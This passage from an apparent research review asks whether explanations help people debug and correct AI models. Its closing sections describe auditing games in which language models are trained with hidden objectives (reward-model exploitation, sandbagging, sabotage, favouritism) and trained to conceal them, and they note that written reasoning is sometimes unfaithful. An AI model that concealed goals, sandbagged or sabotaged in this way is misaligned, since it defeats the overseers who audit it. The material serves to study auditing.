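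However, each of the seven groups had only about six people. The published margin for choosing between models without an explanation is 9.7 percentage points, which is what the standard formula gives for 90 independent answers. These 90 answers came from six people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even with the published margins, the oracle could have raised accuracy in choosing between models by as much as 21 points or lowered it by as much as 5. The experiment shows that a nearly perfect map doesn't guarantee nearly perfect answers, but not that such a map is useless.

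Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models in their own words. In the model-choice task, five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with one of the six without explanations. This is the study's evidence that explanations improved understanding, and it is very thin.

In the blurring task, however, people without explanations were more likely to notice the important pattern, which was that blurring never changed the answer if the model had originally reported no bus or train. Five of the six described it, compared with four of the 12 people with oracle maps and three of the 24 with ordinary maps. The gap between no explanation and ordinary maps is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.002 in an exact test). People with maps seem to have studied the details of individual pictures and missed a simple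 pattern in the answers.

### Plain examples as an alternative

Anyone can look for patterns in a model's answers without an explanation method. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared two explanation methods with this simple alternative. The study used two invented kinds of block animal, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. In the training pictures, the animals' colour and block shape were also associated with the type of animal. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Leg position, colour and block shape were relevant, while the background and the animal's posture were not.

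One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted from the classifier's most confident Peeky predictions to its most confident Stretchy predictions. Another saw counterfactuals, versions of a picture altered gradually until the classifier's prediction changed. A third group saw "concepts", rows of pictures with highlighted regions that corresponded to patterns in the classifier's internal activity.

Sixt and colleagues analysed responses from 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, after excluding those whose written answers suggested they had copied text or misunderstood the task. The first column of the table gives their overall result. The other columns are calculated from the accuracy they report for each attribute, and count it as a false alarm when a participant called an irrelevant attribute relevant.

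| What participants saw | Correct answers | Relevant attributes identified | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of examples | 80.8% | 79% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 91% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 37% | 75% | −1.0 |

The concept explanations misled participants, whose negative *d′* means that they tended to pick out the wrong attributes. Calling every attribute relevant would have been right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many participants expected the display to highlight a relevant feature by itself, but colour, shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal can't separate them.

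Counterfactuals did slightly better than the grid overall, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.44). They did help with the hardest fault, with 82% of people recognising that colour mattered, compared with 59% with the grid. But the counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, by about a tenth as much as the colour. Of the 21 people who said they noticed this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

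The answer key was more debatable for shape than for the other attributes. Changing the shape reversed 3.9% of the classifier's answers, barely more than the 3.6% for changing how far the animal was bent. Sixt and colleagues counted shape as relevant because changing it shifted the classifier's output in a consistent direction.

### Transparent models and data charts

Models that use photographs are difficult to explain because a map can show where a feature is without showing what it is. Models that use tables of numbers avoid this problem, and some are simple enough to display in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such a model in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments.

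Everyone who was given a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but only some saw the formula that produced them. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this version were better at predicting the model's output.

The formula didn't account for whether the number of bathrooms made sense. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't (*p* = 0.003). The second experiment had the same result with prices a tenth as high. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the formula didn't significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction.

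In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew about the model, and the harm disappeared. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were busy with the formula overlooked how strange the apartment was. The results fit this account, but the warning did more than reduce the burden of reading, because it also told people exactly where to look.

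Participants had to correct one prediction rather than find the defect in the model, though the formula was very useful for finding it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom problem themselves by looking at the coefficients, and used it to design their test cases. They say this would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see. The same information can therefore help a developer looking for faults and distract a user trying to price an apartment.

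Professional experience doesn't guarantee success either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular explanation tools. One tool displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), in which each feature's effect can be plotted separately. The other, SHAP, calculates how much each feature contributed to a more complex model's output.

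The researchers asked about six issues that data scientists commonly face. On average, participants recognised 2.5 of them, even though any mention of confusion or a need for more testing counted as recognising an issue. Two of the issues took little investigation to notice. Ten people realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realised that a few misclassified cases were not enough to guide improvements. The other four issues were defects planted in the data, and participants caught them only 11 times out of a possible 44.

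One defect involved missing ages. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, so the chart had a suspicious spike at that age. Four participants questioned the spike. Another wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". The chart had displayed the fault correctly, but this participant took it as a finding about income.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw normal charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The altered charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no significant effect on whether they thought it was ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score on a chart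 for an individual prediction meant.

This is good evidence that people trusted tools they didn't understand. But nobody worked without a tool, so it doesn't show that the tools made people worse at finding faults. The participants who missed the spike at age 38 might also have missed it in the raw data.

### Who or what is to blame?

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used poor methods, poor displays, untrained people or unsuitable tasks. Each reply has some support, and testing each one would require a different experiment.

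In some cases, the explanation methods are clearly at fault. When Adebayo and colleagues reset the upper layers of a neural network, several attribution methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Training people to read those maps would not help them find the fault. To separate bad methods from other causes, researchers can compare the real explanation with an oracle, an explanation known to be correct. If people succeed with the oracle but fail with the real explanation, the method needs improvement. If they fail with both, making the method more accurate probably won't be enough. Im and colleagues made this comparison, but with far too few participants.

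A fair test of displays shows people the same information in different ways, and none of these experiments quite does this. The warning about unusual apartments added information. People in the survey by Kaur and colleagues read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, but the underlying models also differed.

Lack of training can't fully explain why explanations mislead people or fail to help them. Sixt and colleagues required participants to watch three tutorial videos and excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension test, yet the concept explanations still misled people. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training people to read saliency maps didn't improve their performance when they could also see the model's predictions. But participants with more machine-learning experience in the survey by Kaur and colleagues read the charts more accurately and were less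 willing to deploy the model. Experienced people may differ in other ways, so researchers would have to assign training at random to learn whether it helps.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports that the same attribution methods that helped people predict the wolf classifier did not help them understand mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One method, Saliency, was among the worst on the wolf task but the best on a classification task too hard for untrained people. A method's success or failure on one task therefore doesn't show whether it will help on others.

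Asking people whether a model is ready for deployment is a particularly doubtful way to measure whether they have found a fault. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. They may have thought the bias was harmless or the model was still better than nothing. Both experiments by Adebayo and colleagues relied on people's recommendations about deployment, so they may underestimate how many people noticed something wrong. It would be better to ask people what the model relies on, and to ask about deployment separately.

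One experiment could separate several of these causes. Researchers would randomly assign people to get no explanation, a real one or an oracle explanation, and train half of each group with feedback on practice models. Everyone would then judge both faulty and sound models and name any faults they found. If the oracle explanation helped only the trained people, the main problem would be a lack of training. If it helped nobody, the researchers would next change the display or the task.

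Such an experiment is feasible. Suppose 45% of people can name a fault without an explanation, roughly the share who noticed the snow at first, and 65% can with one. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 95 people per group, or 570 for all six groups, which is about half as many as Chu and colleagues recruited.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies address related questions without overturning these results. In some, software searches for the faults. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, isolate the sounds that explain a classifier's decisions and have AI models describe them in words. They then use a language model to look for recurring themes in the descriptions. They found, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. The method may save people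 from going through explanations one at a time, but the study doesn't test whether it makes faults easier for people to find.

*DEXTER* (2025) describes a method that generates pictures and text to explain image classifiers. Its developers used it to discover that none of a classifier's five most important features for "dog sled" included a sled. They also asked 100 people how well the pictures matched the areas the classifier focused on, but people can judge this well without realising that anything is wrong with the classifier.

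*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to a test of debugging. Participants looked at the concepts that two image classifiers used and marked those that seemed irrelevant. But the researchers had told them in the instructions that such classifiers learn spurious correlations, with wolves in snow as the example. For one classifier, the researchers had also added some potentially spurious concepts to the list. The study therefore tests only whether people can recognise a bad concept when prompted to look for one.

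The most encouraging recent result is from the 2026 road-test study by Kenny and colleagues, in which concept labels helped most people revise a mistaken explanation of a self-driving car's behaviour. In the incidents with the cone and the parked cars, the car had already stopped for no good reason, so people knew that something needed explaining. The cyclist incident was a harder test because the car appeared to behave correctly and only the label gave the driver cause for concern. Explanations would be most valuable for this kind of fault, but the evidence comes from one driver, with no comparison group.

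## Do explanations help people correct a model?

In the road test by Kenny and colleagues, the safety driver who noticed the low cyclist label could slow down but could not change the planner. To correct a fault, a person who has noticed it also needs a way to change the model and some idea of which change will work. People can also improve a model without understanding it, for instance by correcting labels, so repair studies need to measure the change in the model separately from the person's understanding.

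### EluciDebug

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) measured both in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It started with five labelled messages for each sport and 1,185 unsorted ones.

The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the new message:

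score(hockey) = *P*(hockey) × *P*(word 1 | hockey) × *P*(word 2 | hockey) × …

EluciDebug displayed every part of this calculation. When a user selected a message, a word cloud showed which words had counted towards each sport and how strongly. The classifier's confidence and a chart of the folder sizes appeared below the word cloud. Another panel listed every word the classifier used, with one bar for the word's probability in hockey messages and another for baseball.

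Users could label messages, add or remove words, and drag the bars up or down. The bars worked because of the way the model estimates a word's probability:

*P*(word | hockey) = (*p* + *F*) / (the sum of *p* + *F* over all the words),

where *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the hockey training messages and *p* normally equals 1. Dragging the hockey bar up increases *p*, as if the word had occurred more often.

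Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder, and "stanley" occurs four times in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. The word's probability is 5/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball. If the folders are the same size and "stanley" is the only known word in a message, the classifier is 83% confident that the message belongs in hockey. If the user raises *p* for hockey from 1 to 6, the hockey probability becomes 10/55 and the confidence rises to 90%.

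After each change, arrows showed how the confidence had moved, and a grey background marked messages whose predicted folder had changed. Users could undo any change to the words.

In the experiment, 77 people with no more than introductory programming experience had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, where they could only label messages.

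| Average per person | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | Not possible | 34.5 |
| Words removed | Not possible | 8.2 |
| Word weights adjusted | Not possible | 18.3 |
| F1 of the classifier they worked on | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on all the words in their labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

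The differences in labelling, F1 and mental-model scores are all significant (p < 0.001), but the two F1 comparisons favour different groups. While people worked, the labels-only classifier used ten words, which the software chose again after each label. The other group added and removed words themselves and ended up with about 36. When the researchers removed the ten-word limit and retrained on all the words, the labels-only group had the higher F1 because it had labelled almost four times as many messages.

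The retraining also ignored the word edits. Classifiers from the group with explanations scored 0.87 without the edits and 0.85 with them, so a plain classifier trained on a participant's 47 labels did about as well as the one the participant had spent half an hour adjusting.

Kulesza and colleagues emphasise that each action by the group with explanations improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by the other group (0.34 points of F1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.16). But the group with explanations performed only about 108 actions in the half hour, while the other group performed 182, presumably because choosing a word takes longer than choosing a folder. Word edits are most useful when there are few messages to label, for instance when a user has just created a folder.

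### Did people understand what they were correcting?

The mental-model test used new topics. Participants read three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then said how the classifier would sort 12 other messages and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in graded their reasons.

Most of the difference between the groups (4.0 of the 5.4 points) came from words that had no obvious connection with a sport but happened to occur in the training messages. However, during the test, only the group with explanations received a sheet listing the important words. Some of their advantage may have come from reading the sheet rather than from what they had learned in the previous half hour.

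Neither group understood the effect of folder size. On questions about it, the group with explanations averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the other group 0.6, although EluciDebug had shown folder size in every explanation. People still improved the classifier without understanding this factor, one of the two that determined its predictions.

Across all 77 people, mental-model scores correlated at 0.28 with the F1 of their classifiers. Kulesza and colleagues see this as confirmation that understanding the model helped people correct it. But the group with explanations scored higher on both measures, which could have produced the correlation even if understanding made no difference within either group.

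### Explanations or better controls?

EluciDebug gave one group both explanations and word controls and the other group neither, so the experiment can't show which helped. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two. It also used hockey and baseball emails and a naive Bayes classifier, but assigned people to six groups. Half the people saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, some people gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the folder, and some named the three words they thought should matter most.

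Each person reviewed 20 emails. The researchers applied the feedback only after the session, so nobody saw the classifier change. In the first experiment, with 178 people, the classifier started at 76.5% accuracy. Labels raised this to an average of 83.6% and words to 86.2%. Seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The second experiment, with 180 people, used a classifier that was already 94.4% accurate. Labels raised its accuracy to 95.1% and words to 95.8%, and explanations again made almost no difference.

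This is the best evidence that the controls, not the explanations, improved accuracy. But the test gave explanations little chance to help. Explanations are especially useful for repair when they show that the model relies on something irrelevant. Participants had no way to reject a highlighted word. They could only name good words, which anyone who knows the two sports can do without an explanation. In EluciDebug, by contrast, people removed an average of 7.4 of the ten words the classifier started with.

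Explanations influenced which words people chose. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words named by people who saw explanations were among those most important to the model, compared with 21% for people who saw none. With the stronger classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. Some people may have taken words from the highlights, which is harmless when the model is right but could reinforce a mistake when it is wrong.

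The comparison between words and labels also depends on how the researchers turned the feedback into a new model. Smith-Renner and colleagues raised the weight of each named word by 20% for one sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that it isn't clear why 20% is the best choice. A different percentage might have widened the gap between words and labels or reversed it.

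A better test would let some groups add and reject words, but show the model's current words to only half of those groups. The other half would type words into an empty box, because an editable list of the model's words is itself an explanation. Two more groups would only label messages, one with explanations and one without. All the groups would have the same amount of time and see the model update as they worked. The researchers would then test everyone's understanding without an explanation sheet.

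Such a study would need to be large to show whether explanations help more when people have word controls. With about 125 people in total, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit from explanations of half a standard deviation. It would need about 500 people to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the benefit with word controls and the benefit without them.

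### Frustration and false expectations

With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to trust or use it. Giving feedback had the opposite effects, so people who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience.

Explanations raised frustration about as much among people who could give feedback as among those who couldn't. This doesn't support Smith-Renner and colleagues' expectation that explanations would frustrate people by revealing errors they couldn't fix. Participants mostly complained about the classifier's mistakes. Their lower trust may have been reasonable, since the classifier was wrong about one email in four.

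The stronger classifier frustrated people less, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But among people who saw no explanation, those who had to name important words trusted the stronger classifier less than those who didn't.

Many people also expected the model to improve by itself. Among those who gave no feedback on the weaker classifier, 47% expected it to do better on new emails, and 53% predicted it would now correctly sort an email it had got wrong earlier. Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Explanations had no significant effect on these expectations. People who believe a model learns from its mistakes may see no need to report them.

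Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system and their estimates of its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved.

### What kinds of feedback have improved text models?

The 15 repair studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey include several kinds of feedback besides labels and word weights. In one study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark irrelevant words in LIME explanations of a newsgroup classifier. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this for three rounds, and the classifier did better on new text after each round.

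Deleting words can't repair a fault that involves many words at once. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore built FIND, which uses word clouds to show the patterns a neural network has learned. People say which patterns are irrelevant, and the researchers switch these off and retrain the rest of the network. FIND worked better on large faults, such as gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on subtler ones, such as a sentiment classifier's difficulty with reviews of a type of product it wasn't trained on.

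People can also give reasons. In a study by Yao and colleagues, people wrote rules for a hate-speech classifier, such as giving more weight to "dumb" when it comes directly before a hateful word. Such rules contain more information than a list of words, but writing them takes more expertise. Other research suggests that lay people are poor at adjusting weights by exact amounts and tend to comment only on the few features that surprise them most.

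Ten of the 15 studies tested real people, but the evidence is narrow. Thirteen studies included text classification, all used English, and only two tested pre-trained language models. None compared methods for updating a model to see which works best for which task, so the survey is little help in choosing among them.

### Helping a robot recover

A person near a stuck household robot usually can't access its software but may be able to move an obstacle. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, showed 45 people videos of a simulated robot failing to fetch objects. Some participants got no explanation, some read only which action had failed, such as "Could not detect the desired object", and some also read the cause, such as something hiding the object. Those who read the cause chose the right remedy significantly more often than the others.

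In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), the same researchers tested whether it also helps to mention the robot's last completed step. They analysed the answers of 70 people, who first diagnosed six failures without help and then 12 more with whatever explanation their group was given. People who were told the cause improved more at choosing a remedy than people who got no explanation (p = 0.007). The group that read both the cause and the last completed step improved most. But mentioning that step had no significant overall effect on the choice of remedy (p = 0.25), so the cause seems to have been the important part.

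Explanations were especially helpful when people couldn't see the problem, such as a malfunction in the robot's motors. For these failures, the group with both kinds of information was significantly better at choosing remedies than the group with no explanation (p = 0.044). For visible problems, such as an object out of reach, none of the explanations significantly improved the choice of remedy.

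More detail can make an explanation less helpful. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021), 90 people saw pictures of cluttered rooms in which a robot had failed to pick something up. Some explanations listed everything the software knew about the object's position and properties. Others kept only the facts relevant to the failure, such as that a newspaper was on top of the credit card. The filtered explanations led people to a correct remedy most often.

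People sometimes found it harder to choose a remedy than to name the cause. When the problem was a single object's position, only filtered explanations based on perfect information significantly improved people's choice of remedy. Filtered explanations produced by the researchers' software helped them diagnose the problem but did not significantly improve their choice.

These experiments tested whether people could choose a remedy, but not whether they could carry it out. Each of the six causes in the 2021 experiment by Das and colleagues had exactly one correct remedy, so anyone who read the cause had little left to work out. The remedies for blocked or distant objects also fix only a single failure. Moving the newspaper lets the robot pick up the card, but the robot will get stuck again the next time something covers an object. This may be good enough for the owner, but the engineer still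 has to repair the fault.

### Debugging as a training exercise

Some researchers use debugging to teach people about an AI system without changing it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) hoped that looking for faults would teach people when to accept an AI system's advice. Bharos (2022), whose master's thesis at Delft University of Technology describes the same experiment, reasoned that debugging gives people both a motive to understand the system and practice in thinking critically about it.

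The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose an answer, saw the AI system's advice with ten highlighted words, and could then change their answer. After ten reviews, 57 people judged eight more in the same way. The other 177 used their next eight reviews for debugging. They corrected the colours of the highlights, said whether the advice was right, and found out what they had missed. Everyone then judged a final ten reviews.

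After the debugging training, people were no better at estimating the system's accuracy, and the accuracy of their own decisions fell from 67% to 63%. When the system's advice contradicted their first choice, they switched to it 28% of the time, down from 34%. The advice was right for 80% of the reviews both before and after the training, so people would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

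He and colleagues suggest that the exercise gave people a bad first impression of the system. They had deliberately made the advice wrong in half of the debugging tasks, which could have taught people to reject it. But across all participants, including those who did no debugging, the average estimate of the system's accuracy hardly changed, from 58.1% before to 57.9% after. The order in which people saw good and bad advice made no significant difference either.

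Debugging may not have caused the decline. When He and colleagues compared the changes in reliance across all the groups, they found no significant differences. Tiredness could also have contributed, since the session lasted 51 minutes on average. It is safest to conclude that the exercise didn't help, without claiming that it did harm.

The exercise may also have taught people little about the AI system. The researchers had corrected the highlights by hand, following published guidelines on how to spot fake reviews, and used the corrected highlights as the answer key. Participants were therefore learning which words should count as evidence of a fake, but they needed to know which words the system actually used to predict its mistakes.

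Nobody used the participants' corrections to update the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can repair one. Researchers could test this by retraining the model on the corrected highlights and evaluating it on new reviews. But hotel reviews would be a poor choice for that test. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider the task unsuitable for human debugging because lay people are so bad at spotting fakes.

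## Do explanations help people debug language models and AI agents?

In most of the experiments on classifiers, a single output could reveal the fault, as with the right photograph of a husky in snow. A fault in a language model may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations. For example, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to treat everybody else normally. A tester who never mentioned Anthropic could question the model for weeks without finding the fault.

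A fault can also be hard to find just because it is rare. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 200, a tester who reads 50 conversations has only about a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of seeing it.

The explanations are different too. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, and the record of its work may be too long to read carefully.

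### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to test whether people can find a hidden tendency in a language model. One group plants a fault in the model, and other people investigate without knowing what the fault is. The first group usually trains the model not to disclose the fault. Without this training the game can be too easy, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often disclosed the fault when asked directly.

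The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and the researchers wanted the model to exploit those mistakes even when users would dislike the result. They first trained it on invented documents describing the mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of them and to conceal its objective.

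Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model messages. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing the objective, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, which researchers then label with descriptions such as "criticism of government".

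Four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often auditors succeed. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The game also doesn't show that the extra access made the difference. If access had been irrelevant and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed.

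The game doesn't show how much each tool contributed either. The successful teams could search documents that described the mistakes the model was exploiting, so a team with a vague suspicion could confirm it by reading. Sparse autoencoders may have suggested where to look, but testing whether they were necessary would require many teams, some with the training data but no autoencoder and others with an autoencoder but no training data.

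Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a later game in which the planted fault was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Investigators who could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the sandbagging models. This fits the fourth team's failure, although hidden ability is especially hard to find by asking questions.

In another game, which Anthropic published in January 2026, a human auditor and an AI agent together judged five models. Anthropic had trained three of them to sabotage its staff's work, for instance by deleting data. The other two had no planted fault, which makes it possible to count false alarms. But the person and the agent gave a joint verdict, so the game can't show how much the person contributed. The sabotaging models also had no training in avoiding detection.

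### AI investigators

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore used AI agents as investigators. Researchers can have agents repeat an investigation as often as they like, so they can compare tools properly.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of hard-coding the expected answers to programming tests. They trained some models on documents about the behaviour and others on example conversations. They then trained each model not to confess to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger form of training.

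The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model until it had produced 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Success across the 56 models |
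|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three unusual ways to prompt the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of users' messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The unusual ways to prompt a model are to have it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or start its answer with words the investigator chose (prefilling). These methods made no difference when the investigator had to use them by itself, but they helped a great deal when a second language model wrote many varied prompts, tried them all and gave the investigator the results. Writing users' messages exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This showed the investigator what to test.

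Five tools used the models' internal activity. The table compares their average success with that of ordinary chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| From example conversations | Within about a point | 3.8 points worse |

Over all 56 models, the gains and losses almost cancel out. But the average includes honesty steering, which did badly and which alters the model's activity instead of explaining it. The other four tools average roughly three points higher than chat, a small gain concentrated in the models that were easiest to audit.

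A sparse autoencoder did help a lot in one case. The model had learned from documents to be sceptical about AI regulation, and ordinary chat revealed this in only one of 16 investigations. With the autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded eight times. Automated prefilling, which needs no access to the model's internal activity, succeeded 15 times.

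The investigator often failed to use good evidence. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a data scientist in the study by Kaur and colleagues saw the suspicious spike at age 38 but took it for a fact about income. Tools also misled the investigator. In investigations where it read Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with ordinary chat, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to test ideas from the reports.

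These success rates are hard to apply to real audits for two reasons. The scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so an investigator could name nine faults that didn't exist and still succeed with the tenth. In a real audit, a developer might have to check all ten. All 56 models also had a planted fault, so the test can't measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a model that had none.

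The results also concern Claude Haiku 4.5, not people. An experienced human auditor might make better use of an autoencoder's output or give up on it sooner. Results from the four human teams can't settle this, because the teams investigated only one model, their access differed, and no team had everything except the interpretability tools.

### Translating internal activity into text

Sparse autoencoders leave the user with long lists of features to interpret, while a newer approach describes a model's internal activity in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the language model under study. One copy receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text, and describes it in words. The other receives only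 the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training puts some pressure on descriptions to be informative. But it doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could come to use words in ways that a human reader would misinterpret.

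Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and checked these findings with independent methods. AI auditors using the method were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than those without it. They could succeed without access to training data, which the human teams in the first auditing game had been able to search.

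These tests, like AuditBench, used faults that researchers had planted by further training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead examined faults that had arisen on their own. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11.

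Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate such faults by editing the prompt and running the model again. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt, but in only one of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The familiar names were evidently the cause. Anyone who can run the model can check this kind of explanation, and an investigation cost about one or two dollars.

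The researchers then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was no more than 15 points. Opus could make up to five calls to one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity).

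None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after another Claude model spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools' explanations usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's explanations included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Planted faults are easier to find because they can leave a trace that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may show up in its activity when nobody has mentioned it. Gemma's mistake left no such trace because the words "max" and "min" were already in the prompt.

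This is strong evidence against assuming that success in auditing games carries over to ordinary faults, but weaker evidence that the tools are useless for debugging. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that a change to the prompt could explain, which a developer can investigate without any interpretability tool. The tools might be more useful when the cause lies elsewhere, such as in the training data.

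One case study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues was of this kind. A model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in this and the paper's three other case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. They already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even a good guess needs confirming, and a tool could still save time by showing which of several guesses to check first.

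Some methods compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron before and after further training, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison suits a developer who has both versions and wants to know what the training changed, but it can't help with a fault that was already in the earlier version.

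Anthropic has begun to use such tools in its safety work anyway. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including investigations into the causes of bad behaviour. The team also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. A monitor that picks out conversations that deserve a closer look is useful even when its description of what the model was thinking is partly wrong, but someone who retrains a model because of that description needs it to be right about the cause.

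### The model's own account

A model's written reasoning is much easier to get than a translation of its internal activity. To test whether the written reasoning is faithful, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed its answer. In that case, written reasoning that justifies B without mentioning the professor leaves out a cause of the answer.

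The same can happen without a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning. They found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even after reading that reasoning, and some where the reasoning was unfaithful.

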